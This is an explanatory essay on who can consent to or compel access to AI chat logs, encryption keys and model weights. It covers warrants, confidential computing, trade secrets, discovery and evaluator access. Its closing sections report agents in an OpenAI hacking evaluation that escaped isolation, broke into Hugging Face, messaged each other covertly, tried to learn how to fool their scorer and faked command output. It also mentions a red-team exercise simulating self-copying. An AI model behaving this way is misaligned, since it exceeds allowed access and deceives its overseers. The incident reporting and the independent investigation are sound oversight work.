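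BitLocker creates a recovery key for people who forget their passwords. They can keep it on their own device, but PC Gamer's *Microsoft says sure, it'll hand over your encrypted data to the FBI* describes storage in Microsoft's cloud as the default. In this case Microsoft had the keys, so it gave them to the FBI. One defendant, Charissa Tenorio, pleaded not guilty, and her lawyer said the prosecution's material from her computer referred to the keys.

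TechRepublic's *Microsoft Shared BitLocker Keys With FBI, Raising Privacy Fears* (2026) reports that Microsoft receives about 20 requests for BitLocker keys a year and cannot meet many of them because the user never uploaded the key. Whether Microsoft can unlock a laptop in response to a warrant therefore depends on a setting the owner may have overlooked. Without the key, the government may be unable to unlock the device. In 2025 a forensic expert at the US immigration agency ICE admitted in a court document that the agency lacked the tools to break into BitLocker-protected devices.

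Microsoft promises in *The CLOUD Act*, a briefing for customers, that it does not give any government "our encryption keys or the ability to break our encryption". This is consistent with the Guam case only if "our encryption keys" means only those that protect Microsoft's own systems, but a customer could easily read the promise more broadly.

Microsoft's spokesman defended the design by saying that customers are best placed to decide how to manage their keys. The cryptographer Matthew Green replied that Microsoft had chosen to hold access to private data on private computers, and that Apple and Google had shown it could do otherwise. Backups help people who would otherwise lose their files for good, but a company can keep a backup that it cannot open itself, as Apple and Meta allow for some of theirs. Convenience is therefore a better explanation for why Microsoft stores the keys than for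 why it can read them.

A judge authorised the search of the laptops, and Microsoft supplied the means to carry it out. Microsoft did not consent to the search, and nobody asked the owners for their consent.

### Why a model has to read the prompt

Device encryption suits messages and backups because the provider only carries or stores them. A chatbot has to compute an answer by turning the prompt into numbers and multiplying them by the model's weights, layer after layer, to produce each piece of text. Ordinary encryption destroys the patterns this arithmetic depends on, so the machine needs both the prompt and the weights in readable form. Apple gives this as the reason it could not simply extend its messaging service's encryption.

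Fully homomorphic encryption allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them, but it is still far too slow to run a large chatbot.

Some services therefore protect saved chats but leave the live conversation readable. Lumo, a chatbot that the Swiss company Proton launched in July 2025, encrypts saved chats so that Proton cannot open them. Proton's servers must still decrypt each new message to answer it, so users rely on Proton's promise not to keep a copy. In November 2025, while resisting the news organisations' demand, OpenAI said it planned to add device-side encryption to ChatGPT. Encrypting saved chats this way would keep OpenAI from producing them in a later lawsuit, but its model would still have to process each prompt unencrypted.

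### Renting a machine the owner cannot look into

Confidential computing tries to protect data while a computer works on it. The processor sets aside an area of memory and encrypts everything in it with a key that stays inside the chip. The host can start and stop this area, but an administrator who copies the memory gets encrypted data, even with full control of the rest of the machine.

The customer also needs to know that the area is real and that the right program is running in it. It learns this through remote attestation, a signed proof from the chip of what code is running. Suppose a developer wants to run its model on a rented server without letting the host see the weights:

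1. On its own computers, the developer encrypts the weights and uploads the scrambled file. It keeps the key.
2. The developer writes the program that will run the model and calculates its hash. Changing a single character of the program would change the hash.
3. The host starts a protected area on the rented server and loads the program. The program creates a fresh pair of keys inside the area: a public key that anyone may use to encrypt a message to it, and a private key that alone can open such a message.
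4. The chip calculates the hash of what the host has loaded. It signs a report containing the hash, the public key and a random number that the developer has just sent, which prevents the host from passing off an old report as new.
5. The developer checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and the hash against its list of approved programs. If both match, it encrypts the key to the weights with the area's public key and sends it.
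6. The program recovers the key, decrypts the weights inside the protected area and begins answering requests.

If the host had altered the program to save a copy of the weights, the hash in the report would not match and the developer would not release the key. Large models also need graphics processors, which have their own memory, so the developer must check those chips the same way. Recent NVIDIA processors can produce such reports.

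If the detective serves a warrant on this host, he gets the encrypted file, the dates the server ran, its network traffic and the bills. From the file's size he could estimate how many weights the model has. To get the weights themselves, he must go to the developer. Microsoft says that its version of this technology leaves it "incapable of accessing data without customer assistance and consent". Consent here is a technical step in which the customer releases a key to a program it has approved.

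The protection works only against the host. If the software firm rented a protected server to run the clinic's assistant, the host could not read the patient's words while the server processed them, but the firm's program could, and the firm could write it to save them all.

AWS makes a similar claim about its ordinary rented servers. It designed their Nitro hardware so that its staff cannot access customers' workloads. The security firm NCC Group has reviewed the design, and AWS's service terms include the restriction. Customers rely on AWS as both host and hardware maker. When an independent company makes the chip, the host would need that company's help, or a flaw in its work, to forge a report.

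### Private chatbots

Companies that answer personal requests in the cloud have built on these methods to try to keep their own staff from reading the requests. In Apple's system, introduced in 2024, an iPhone checks the certificates of several servers and then encrypts the request so that only those servers can open it. The load balancers that pass it along have no key. The server deletes the request after sending the answer. It has no remote login for engineers and no general logging, and apart from answers, only a fixed list of measurements can leave it.

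Apple has since moved some of this work to Google's data centres, where it runs on Intel and NVIDIA chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* states that Apple keeps complete control of the software and that its devices will trust only software Apple has approved. Google hosts the work, but the system is designed to prevent both Google and Apple's staff from reading user data. Apple says it does not rely on confidential computing alone. For components that could leak user data if someone tampered with them, it requires proof rooted in at least two independent manufacturers. When Apple announced the move, it planned to phase in all the protections over a summer preview.

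| System | Who offers it | Who runs the machines | Whom the design excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private Cloud Compute in Apple's data centres | Apple | Apple | Apple's staff |
| Private Cloud Compute on Google Cloud | Apple | Google | Apple's staff and Google |
| WhatsApp's Private Processing, announced in April 2025 | Meta | Meta | Meta's staff |
| Google's Private AI Compute, announced in November 2025 | Google | Google | Google's staff |

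WhatsApp uses its system for tasks such as summarising unread messages, and Google uses its own for some Pixel phone features. Confer, a chatbot from Moxie Marlinspike, founder of the messaging service Signal, goes further by keeping the keys to saved chats on users' devices. Most people instead talk to chatbots through ordinary ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini accounts, whose providers can read the conversations.

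Apple's design would make it difficult to carry out even a valid warrant for one person's requests. The request carries no name, another company's relay hides the phone's network address, and the load balancer chooses servers without information about who sent the request. Apple wanted to stop an attacker from steering a chosen victim's requests to a compromised server, but investigators would also have to compromise much of the system to reach one suspect's requests.

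A government might instead try to make Apple install software that copies requests. Apple's devices send data to a server only if the hash of the server's software appears in a public log, and Apple cannot remove an entry from that log unnoticed. A secret change would therefore leave a public record. But Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish the software behind an entry, so outside researchers might not know for some time what the change did.

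These systems also remove some of the provider's discretion. Anthropic could report the Florida woman's threat because its staff could read the message. A provider whose staff had no access to messages could not have sent the text to the sheriff. It could run a classifier inside the protected area that sends out warnings, but a government could then ask it to send out more information about the conversation. Designing a chatbot so that the company can warn the police about violent users therefore conflicts with keeping conversations private.

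### What the protection leaves out

Users of confidential computing must still trust the company that makes the chip, because the proof that the protections are in place depends on that company's signature. In 2025, researchers with physical access to a machine broke some of these protections, and a host has physical access to its own machines.

Attestation shows which program is running, but the report is valid even if the program the customer approved has a flaw. Apple publishes its software so that outsiders can look for such flaws, and pays researchers who find them. A developer renting a protected server usually keeps its code private, so users must rely on the developer's description of what the approved program does.

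A promise to keep nothing may also cover only one use of the data. *PCC* (2024), a review of Apple's design by the security firm Trail of Bits, accepted that a server could keep nothing of a request after answering it, but not that training could work the same way, because a trained model retains something of its data. Apple's description mentions only answering requests. If a company trained a model on conversations inside a protected area, its staff could not read them directly, but the model might repeat parts of them once it was taken out.

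Deleting data from a server does not delete it from the user's phone. In the vandalism case, police read the suspect's ChatGPT history on the phone they had seized, and no safeguard on the server would have affected that search.

### When the provider keeps nothing

Some providers offer business customers zero data retention, which means that the provider reads the conversation as it answers but does not store prompts or answers afterward. A warrant for last month's conversations would yield only account and billing records, and the provider would hold no conversations that anyone could consent to release.

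After Magistrate Judge Wang's preservation order of May 2025, OpenAI told business customers with zero-retention agreements that the order did not affect them because OpenAI had never created logs of their data. A provider that never makes a record is in a different position from one that makes a record and later destroys it.

Zero retention, however, is usually a contractual promise that is hard for customers to check. In the Dragos experiment, researchers sent test links with a zero-retention option switched on, and strangers still opened them. The promise may also have exceptions for safety review, as Anthropic's does for some models, and it covers only the company that makes it. If the software firm saves the patient's chats in its own database, the detective can serve his warrant on the firm instead of the AI company.

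The promise also does not prevent surveillance of future conversations. Under the federal Wiretap Act, a judge can order the interception of messages in transit and require a company to help. Investigators must show more than for an ordinary warrant, including that normal methods have failed, would probably fail or would be too dangerous.

### Having the key and having the right

A host that cannot read the patient's conversation cannot disclose its contents. Holding the decryption key does not by itself give anyone authority to consent to access. The software firm, the clinic and the patient keep whatever rights they had, but those rights are of little practical use unless the key holder cooperates.

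If the software firm keeps its key outside the host, the host can give the detective only an encrypted file, even if the patient signs a form allowing it to release her conversation. She may give that consent under the Stored Communications Act as the conversation's originator. The detective must then ask the firm to decrypt the file, and the firm may refuse because her consent permits disclosure but does not require it. Soelberg's estate would face a harder problem if he had encrypted his chats on his own device. His administrator might have full authority to consent under the Massachusetts reasoning in *Ajemian*, but there might be nobody left who could decrypt the chats.

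Someone may also hold a key without any right to let others use it. The software firm might pay a security company to store its keys, or a former engineer might have kept a copy. Like the woman who unlocked the apartment in *Illinois v. Rodriguez*, the engineer would have a key but no common authority, though the police might rely on his consent if they reasonably believed that he still worked for the software firm. A detective who knew that the security company was only storing the key could not rely on that company's consent.

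Encryption also strengthens the user's position on the questions that come before consent. A host that cannot read a file cannot have searched it privately, so the police cannot claim they are only repeating the company's search. It is also harder to argue that a person shared her words with a company that could not read them, which further weakens the case for applying the third-party doctrine. The test under the Stored Communications Act, by contrast, is whether the provider is authorised to read the content, not whether it is able to.

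Police who cannot get consent can use legal process against the key holder. If the key holder is a company, it must normally decrypt the conversation or persuade a judge to set the demand aside, because the Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination protects individuals, not corporations. Deleting the key after receiving the demand could be obstruction of justice. Governments in other countries may also be able to order a provider to make data readable.

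An individual has stronger grounds to refuse. If only the patient could unlock the chat, ordering her to enter her passcode might force her to give evidence against herself. State courts disagree about this. Massachusetts's highest court allows such an order if the state proves beyond a reasonable doubt that the person knows the passcode, but Pennsylvania's highest court refused to make a suspect reveal the password to his computer.

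## Who can open model weights to an outsider?

A developer that keeps its own encryption keys can stop a host from reading its weights. If the host can read them, the developer has to rely on its legal rights. Suppose the patient's dizziness was a dangerous reaction to her new tablet, and the assistant told her to keep taking it. She sues the software firm, and her expert witness wants to examine the model that gave the advice.

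### Secrecy, copyright and licences

The developer's strongest right in its weights is usually a trade secret. Under the federal trade-secrets statute, information is a trade secret if its owner takes "reasonable measures" to keep it secret and it is valuable because competitors do not know it and cannot readily work it out by fair means. The weights of a closed model fit this description well, since a rival with a copy could sell the same service without paying for the training. The statute forbids people who owe a duty of secrecy from disclosing the information without the owner's consent.

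A company can share a trade secret with other companies and still take reasonable measures to protect it. In *Rockwell Graphic Systems v. DEV Industries* (1991), a maker of printing presses had given engineering drawings to outside machine shops under confidentiality agreements, and a competitor obtained some of them. The trial judge dismissed Rockwell's claim because it had not guarded the drawings carefully enough. The Seventh Circuit reversed because perfect security would cost too much and get in the way of the work. A developer that stores weights with a host under a promise of confidentiality is in a similar position. But the Supreme Court warned in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that an owner who tells a secret to people with no duty to keep it loses its property right. A developer therefore needs a confidentiality agreement before it shows its weights to any outsider.

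Copyright would be a broader right, because the developer could enforce it against people who had promised nothing. However, copyright requires a human author, and a training program sets the weights. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that weights are largely uncopyrightable and may be purely functional. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) agrees but notes that there is no settled precedent. The opposing argument is that people choose the data, algorithm and settings, and *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) treats it as an open question whether those choices amount to authorship. It also suggests that weights may be a compressed copy of the training data. In that case, authors whose books were used in training might be able to object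 to copying of the weights, but they could not give anyone access to them.

Licence terms protect model weights less well if copyright does not cover the weights. According to Henderson and Lemley, the terms bind at most the people who deal with the company, and some courts will not enforce a contract that forbids copying something copyright does not protect. This weakness matters less for closed weights, because trade-secret law supports a promise to keep them confidential.

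### The developer and its host

When a developer stores weights on rented machines, the developer is normally the party that can consent to outside access. It owns the trade secret and holds the account, and the Stored Communications Act requires the account owner's consent. The host only stores the file for the developer. If the host gave the patient's expert a copy just because he asked, it would probably breach its contract and could also face a trade-secret claim.

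Some hosts have their own rights to the models they host. In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models would run until 2032. The trade-secrets statute treats a licence holder as an owner of the secret, so a licensed host may be able to sue someone who steals the weights. But the host cannot show the weights to outsiders unless its licence allows it.

Only people with authority to speak for a company can agree to outside access on its behalf. An engineer at the developer may be able to download the weights for her work, but that does not entitle her to give them to a friend at a university. US law makes an exception for whistleblowers, who may disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer if they do so solely to report a suspected violation of law.

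### Managed platforms

As a customer of a service like Amazon Bedrock, the software firm has bought only the right to send questions to the model and receive answers, so it has no weights to give the expert.

It can let him question the assistant, though, and that may be all he needs. He could type in the patient's words and check whether the model repeats the advice. He would need the same version of the model and the same instructions the software firm had given it, and he would have to repeat the question many times, because a model's answers can vary between attempts.

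To study the weights themselves, he would need the developer's agreement. The developer could show him the copy on its own computers, but not the host's copy, which answered the patient. If he suspected that the host had compressed its copy to save money, he would also need the host's cooperation. The host could calculate a hash of its file for the developer to compare with the hash of its own copy, without either company having to reveal the weights.

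### Weights on a customer's machines

Some banks and armed forces want to run a model on their own machines so that no prompt leaves the building. The developer hands over the weights and depends on the customer to keep them secure. In January 2024, an unfamiliar model appeared on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, said it was a version of one of the company's older models, leaked by an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer.

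A detective would have a better argument for relying on consent from such a customer than from a cloud host. The customer runs the model every day for its own purposes, which is closer to the joint control in *Matlock*. The customer might break its contract by agreeing, but a court could still find the search lawful.

When the customer is a US federal agency, the public can request its records under the Freedom of Information Act. The Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and a criminal statute punishes federal employees who reveal trade secrets without legal authority. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court held that the government may owe compensation if it promises to keep a company's secret and then discloses it. An agency that has a model on its computers therefore has no general power to share the weights.

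### Private repositories

Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022) let users make a repository private, visible only to themselves or members of their organisation. Users own what they upload. The company promises "reasonable and appropriate measures" to keep private content confidential, but says it may access or share users' "private information" as its privacy policy allows. ConductAtlas summarises that policy as permitting access to private content without consent for the company's "legitimate interests".

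"Private information" could mean the weights or only details about the user. If it means the weights, Hugging Face's terms give it more freedom than AWS's customer agreement gives Amazon. A company accused of stealing weights from a private repository might argue that a developer who accepted those terms had not taken reasonable measures to protect them. That argument is not strong, because Hugging Face also promises confidentiality and courts do not demand perfect security. Still, a developer with valuable weights would do better to negotiate its own contract or encrypt the file before uploading it.

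### Fine-tuned weights

Fine-tuned weights can contain two companies' secrets. If the software firm fine-tunes a closed model on the clinic's past conversations, anyone who copies the new weights gets most of what the developer built and might also be able to extract some of the conversations.

The training method partly determines whose agreement an outsider needs. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so the developer's work and the customer's data end up mixed in one file. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which needs less computing power, leaves the original weights alone and learns a correction to them. A model consists largely of grids of numbers. For a 4,096 × 4,096 grid W, LoRA uses W + BA, where B might be 4,096 × 16 and A 16 × 4,096. Training changes only the 131,072 numbers in A and B, compared with nearly 16.8 million in W. The firm can save A and B as a separate file, called an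 adapter.

The firm could show someone the adapter without revealing the original weights, W, so it may not need the developer's permission unless its contract says otherwise. If it merges the adapter into W, the resulting file exposes both companies' contributions, and both should agree before anyone opens it. The developer has good reason to refuse. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) shows that someone who has several merged LoRA versions of one model can reconstruct the original. A developer that let a few customers publish their merged versions could therefore expose its original weights.

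The clinic may also have a say, because its health-privacy contract with the software firm could forbid the firm to share the weights with anyone else if patients' records were used in training. If the firm started from a model that anyone can download, the model's developer has no secret to protect, so the firm and the clinic can decide between themselves, subject to the model's licence.

### Published weights

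Nobody needs permission to inspect weights that the developer has published. Under Hugging Face's terms, a user who makes a repository public grants every other user a perpetual, irrevocable licence to copy its contents, although a licence notice in the repository can set different conditions. Deleting the repository does not remove other people's copies. Business Standard's *Nvidia's $12.9 billion Hugging Face bet is about more than AI models* reports that even the companies that signed a July 2026 letter supporting open weights acknowledged that developers have less control after release.

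Many developers try to keep some control through licences. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* finds that 17.8% of the models it examined have custom licences that restrict their use, and that Google's Gemma models, another 3.4%, come with a separate use policy. These terms limit what people do with the weights but don't limit who may look at them. Henderson and Lemley found in 2024 that no developer had sued for damages or an injunction to enforce such terms.

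In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week, someone had posted them for anyone to download. Meta then sent the code-sharing site GitHub a copyright notice to have a tool for downloading the weights removed, although Meta's copyright in them was doubtful.

The patient's expert could download an open model without asking anyone, but he would still need permission to see anything unpublished, such as the model's training logs, its unreleased versions, or the software firm's private adapter.

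### Warrants and the 2017 guidance

Police can serve a warrant on the host even if the developer objects. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Seeking Enterprise Customer Data Held by Cloud Service Providers* (2017) explains why federal prosecutors should normally approach the customer first.

The reasons for asking the customer rather than the host are mostly practical. Getting data from a host often takes longer. The host may also have no tools for picking out one employee's files, or may hold only encrypted data. The customer's lawyers can help investigators find the relevant records without collecting too much, and can raise objections such as attorney–client privilege. Before contacting the customer, prosecutors can require the host to preserve a copy in case someone deletes the original.

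The guidance allows for cases where prosecutors have to go to the host, such as when the customer's whole business is criminal, its staff cannot extract the data, or contacting it could endanger a cooperating witness. Microsoft's *DOJ’s newly released recommended practices are a win* (2017) welcomed the advice as support for the principle that requests should go to the businesses that own the data. This overstates the guidance, since the department maintains that prosecutors can legally compel either the host or the customer.

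The department wrote mainly with email in mind, and not all of its reasons apply to weights. Investigators who want a single file are less likely to collect too much. A developer's lawyers could still ask a judge for conditions on the file's use, or offer to run the investigators' tests themselves. If prosecutors used a preservation request first, the host would copy the weights before their owner knew about the investigation.

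The guidance also fits managed platforms badly because it defines an enterprise as an organisation that pays a provider for storage. On Bedrock that is the software firm, so a prosecutor who followed the definition literally to get the weights might contact a company that has never had them. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Tells Prosecutors to Gather Information from Subject Companies* (2017) notes that many cloud customers name a contact for the host to notify of government requests. A developer could ask for the same arrangement in its contract with the platform.

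### Inspection in a lawsuit

The patient's expert has no warrant, but the patient's lawyers can subpoena the developer. Trade secrets are not immune from discovery. A judge weighs the need for the evidence against the harm disclosure could cause, and can set strict conditions.

Judges have mostly set these conditions for source code and training data. In the copyright suit that Disney and others brought against the image generator Midjourney, a 2026 order also covered weights. Midjourney wanted to know how the studios used AI themselves, and the order required them to produce documents "sufficient to show" their development of image and video generators for consumers, including any "training datasets, datasources, or model weights" (Tushnet 2026, *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used*). A company might satisfy that wording by describing its weights, so the order does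 not give an opponent a working copy.

A February 2025 agreement between Anthropic and a group of authors shows what closer inspection could look like. The parties filed their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Training Data and Source Code Inspection* (2025) for a judge's approval in a copyright suit. Under its terms:

- The authors' lawyers and experts would examine the material in a secure room, on a computer with no internet connection.
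- They would show photo identification, sign a log and leave their phones and cameras outside.
- They could take notes but not copy the data into them, and Anthropic could watch from outside the room to prevent copying.
- They could ask for printouts of reasonable portions, and Anthropic would have five business days to object.

The agreement provided ordinary tools for searching and analysing data, but these would not be enough for weights. Reading the numbers in a large model reveals little unless someone can run it, so the developer would have to lend the expert powerful processors as well as a room.

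Judges can also decide which outsiders see the material. In July 2025, a magistrate judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California barred Ben Zhao, an expert chosen by artists suing Stability AI and other image-generator companies, from seeing the companies' most confidential files (*Order Granting Defendants’ Request Regarding Disclosure to Dr. Zhao*, 2025). Zhao is a computer scientist who leads the development of Nightshade, a tool that alters images to disrupt models trained on them. The judge found that his work put him in an "adversarial posture" towards the companies (quoted in Stability AI's *Defendants’ Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion for Relief*, 2025). She was concerned that he might disclose what he learned in later research, even unintentionally, and found that the artists could hire someone else. The district judge upheld her decision in August (*Order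 Denying Relief from Pretrial Order of Magistrate Judge*, 2025).

The ruling did not stop Zhao from testifying, but it would worry researchers who specialise in breaking AI systems, since they are often best able to examine one. If the patient's expert had published attacks on the developer's models, the developer would probably cite the ruling.

Companies do not always get the restrictions they want. In the authors' suit against Meta, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected a limit of five paper copies of source code, partly because asking Meta for more would have revealed how the authors were working with their experts.

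### Export rules

Sometimes a developer is willing to share its weights but the government forbids it. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence to export the unpublished weights of the most powerful models, those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

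Older rules can still prevent access. The department treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country, so a developer could need a licence before showing its weights to a foreign expert. The department also requires a licence to supply American technology to many listed companies, even if the technology is otherwise unrestricted. If a developer trained a model on military technical data, the State Department's stricter arms rules might apply.

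The Commerce Department generally does not treat sending or storing unclassified technology abroad as an export if it is end-to-end encrypted. But giving someone the decryption key can require the same licence as giving them the technology. A developer may therefore be free to keep an encrypted file on a server in another country but need a licence to open it for a researcher there.

### When the developer or the host changes hands

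A rival that buys a developer's shares can appoint the people who decide who sees the weights, although it does not own the weights directly. If it buys only the weights, it decides who sees them, subject to any licences the seller had already granted.

If a developer goes bankrupt, a trustee may take over from its managers. The Supreme Court held in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Weintraub* (1985) that a bankrupt company's trustee can waive the company's attorney–client privilege, and by the same reasoning a trustee could probably let outsiders see its weights. The trustee's job is to raise money for creditors, so the first outsiders to see the weights would probably be bidders who had signed confidentiality agreements. A customer that already has the weights on its own machines under licence can often keep using them, because bankruptcy law protects licensees of trade secrets.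 If the host goes bankrupt, its creditors have no claim to its customers' files, but a developer might have little time to move them.

A sale of the host may also give a competitor possession of a developer's weights. In September 2026 NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips used in AI and also publishes its own models, agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. In its announcement, NVIDIA promises that the site will remain open to every model builder and that users will not need NVIDIA's chips, but does not mention private repositories. Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?* cites a Reuters report that the Justice Department is examining whether the deal would harm competition. As of October 2026, the companies expected the sale to close in the first half of 2027.

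Until the purchase closes, NVIDIA is an outsider, and competition law restricts what sensitive information merging companies may share. The purchase will not by itself give NVIDIA permission to study its rivals' private weights. A developer that uploaded a file for storage agreed only to have it stored. An NVIDIA researcher who used the file to improve NVIDIA's models could be liable for taking a trade secret, even if NVIDIA owned the website.

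Hugging Face's terms leave some room for argument, however. They let the company carry out its obligations through affiliates, which would include NVIDIA after the sale, and transfer its contracts to a successor without users' consent. The privacy policy, as ConductAtlas quotes it, lets Hugging Face share "User Information and Personal information" with companies that join the group through a merger or sale. That probably covers account details but not weights, though NVIDIA could learn from those details which companies store models on Hugging Face. Like AWS, Hugging Face can change its terms by posting new ones, which take effect after ten days.

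After SpaceX bought the parent of the coding tool Cursor, OpenAI said it would withdraw its models from Cursor in November 2026 because it could not be sure that SpaceX would respect its contract, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026). A developer with private weights on Hugging Face can similarly close its account before the sale to Nvidia. Hugging Face commits to making commercially reasonable efforts to delete the files within 90 days, but reserves the right to keep information in its backups.

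## Who can admit auditors, evaluators and regulators?

Safety auditors usually see a developer's model or logs by invitation or under a law that requires the developer to admit them, rather than through a warrant or lawsuit. A developer that invites an auditor is using its own authority over its secrets, so it can set conditions and end the access. A regulator does not need the developer's agreement, but its powers cover only the companies and records specified in the law.

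### What companies have shown evaluators

The most limited access lets an outside evaluator send questions to a model before its release, much as customers do afterwards. The evaluator sees the model's answers but not how it reached them. OpenAI gave more access in 2025, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, tested GPT-5. METR used an AI system to review the model's reasoning (the text it writes while working towards an answer) and detected many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist" meant to confirm that the results were not misleading, though METR relied on OpenAI's word for the answers.

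Four companies supplied internal models and non-public information for a METR report in May 2026, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The podcast host Robert Wiblin says a tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic, playing an evil Claude that was trying to run copies of itself without the company noticing.

An evaluator studying a model's internal calculations needs the weights, or tools connected to them. The developer can allow this on its own machines without handing over a copy, much as Anthropic agreed to do with training data for the authors' experts. Apollo Research (2026), another evaluator, describes the pre-release access that companies gave as voluntary, so a company can refuse it next time.

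### One attack in two companies' logs

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release, could hack. It used ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an AI agent must break into a piece of software, and turned off some safeguards to see what the models could do. The agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access. But they used the service that supplied them with software to exchange messages, exploited a flaw in it to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

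Hugging Face published its first report of the incident on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were involved. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face did not need anyone's permission to use these records. Although the agents had worked partly through accounts whose owners had exposed their credentials online, a provider may disclose even users' content to protect its own property.

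Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the attack commands. It then ran an open model on its own machines, so neither the attackers' data nor the stolen credentials left the company. If the commercial services had accepted the log, their operators would have received the credentials too.

Hugging Face later published a longer timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The timeline drew partly on logs that Hugging Face had retrieved from a sandbox (an isolated virtual computer) that the agents had taken over as a base. The sandbox belonged to a customer of Modal, another cloud company, and that customer would ordinarily decide whether to permit access. The customer's application required no login, but leaving an application open is not consent.

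OpenAI had the agents' transcripts, including their reasoning, and the messages they had left for each other. The transcripts came from internal tests, so OpenAI could show them to outsiders without asking any customer. According to OpenAI, the attack did not affect its customers' data.

The companies compared their records and found matches. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in, and that the name of OpenAI's software server appeared in its own investigation.

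| Record | Who held it | What it could show | Who could release it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's platform logs | Hugging Face | What the agents did on its servers | Hugging Face, except for customers' private content |
| Logs in the Modal sandbox | Modal's customer; Hugging Face recovered some | Commands sent from the agents' base | Modal's customer |
| Agents' transcripts and messages | OpenAI | What the agents did and their stated reasons | OpenAI, except perhaps for secrets taken from others |
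| Weights of the research model | OpenAI | How the model would behave in new tests | OpenAI |

The two sets of records also supported different conclusions about motive. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test solutions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which drew on the agents' reasoning, concluded that they seemed mainly to want to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Only OpenAI could release the evidence for METR's conclusion.

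OpenAI's permission may not have covered everything in its transcripts. The agents had downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories and a private file from one user's account, and the transcripts might have reproduced some of this material. Hugging Face was cooperating with OpenAI by then, but a less friendly victim could have objected to having its secrets shown to a third party.

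### The terms of METR's investigation

OpenAI invited METR to study the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI-safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They received about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. METR took no payment, but it used free access to OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by its own estimate.

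OpenAI agreed at the outset that METR could describe the terms publicly, so readers can see how much the company controlled. OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered, although the agents had begun leaving unauthorised messages in May and compromised OpenAI's own systems after the period ended. The two sides agreed on seven questions, which excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) adds that the team did not see OpenAI's own report before publication.

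The investigators could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. On their first two visits they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected with a keyword search. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied a much larger set. They could not question the research model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident (OpenAI, 2026), and told METR that its own researchers could not use it either.

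OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. METR's private version quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed thirty quotations in the published version, so METR paraphrased others. METR stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions.

Some readers who commented on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong thought these terms too restrictive. One argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and refuse METR access to the next incident. METR acknowledged this kind of pressure, writing that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators had affected its judgement calls in drafting and editing, though it stood by its conclusions. The criticism of the terms is fair, but METR's report still gave the public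 an account of the motive that differed from Hugging Face's and drew on evidence that no outsider could have demanded at the time.

Full permission to read logs does not guarantee that the logs are accurate. METR found that agents had faked the output of some commands in more than 7% of the transcripts, apparently as small experiments. By 19 July, agents had also gained administrator access to the system that held the message board, a day before OpenAI made the copy that METR studied. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had altered the messages but could not rule it out.

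OpenAI also hired the security firm CrowdStrike, partly to assist its outside lawyers. Companies often use that arrangement to keep an investigator's findings privileged. The public may therefore learn less from CrowdStrike's work than from METR's, even if CrowdStrike saw more.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It also argues that many risks depend on how a company monitors its models as well as on the models themselves.

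Anthropic announced in October that METR had begun work. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's publications. It can ask for removals only in narrow categories, including customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture details. METR may tell readers what kind of material it removed and whether it agreed with the removal. These terms are much better for METR than OpenAI's terms in August.

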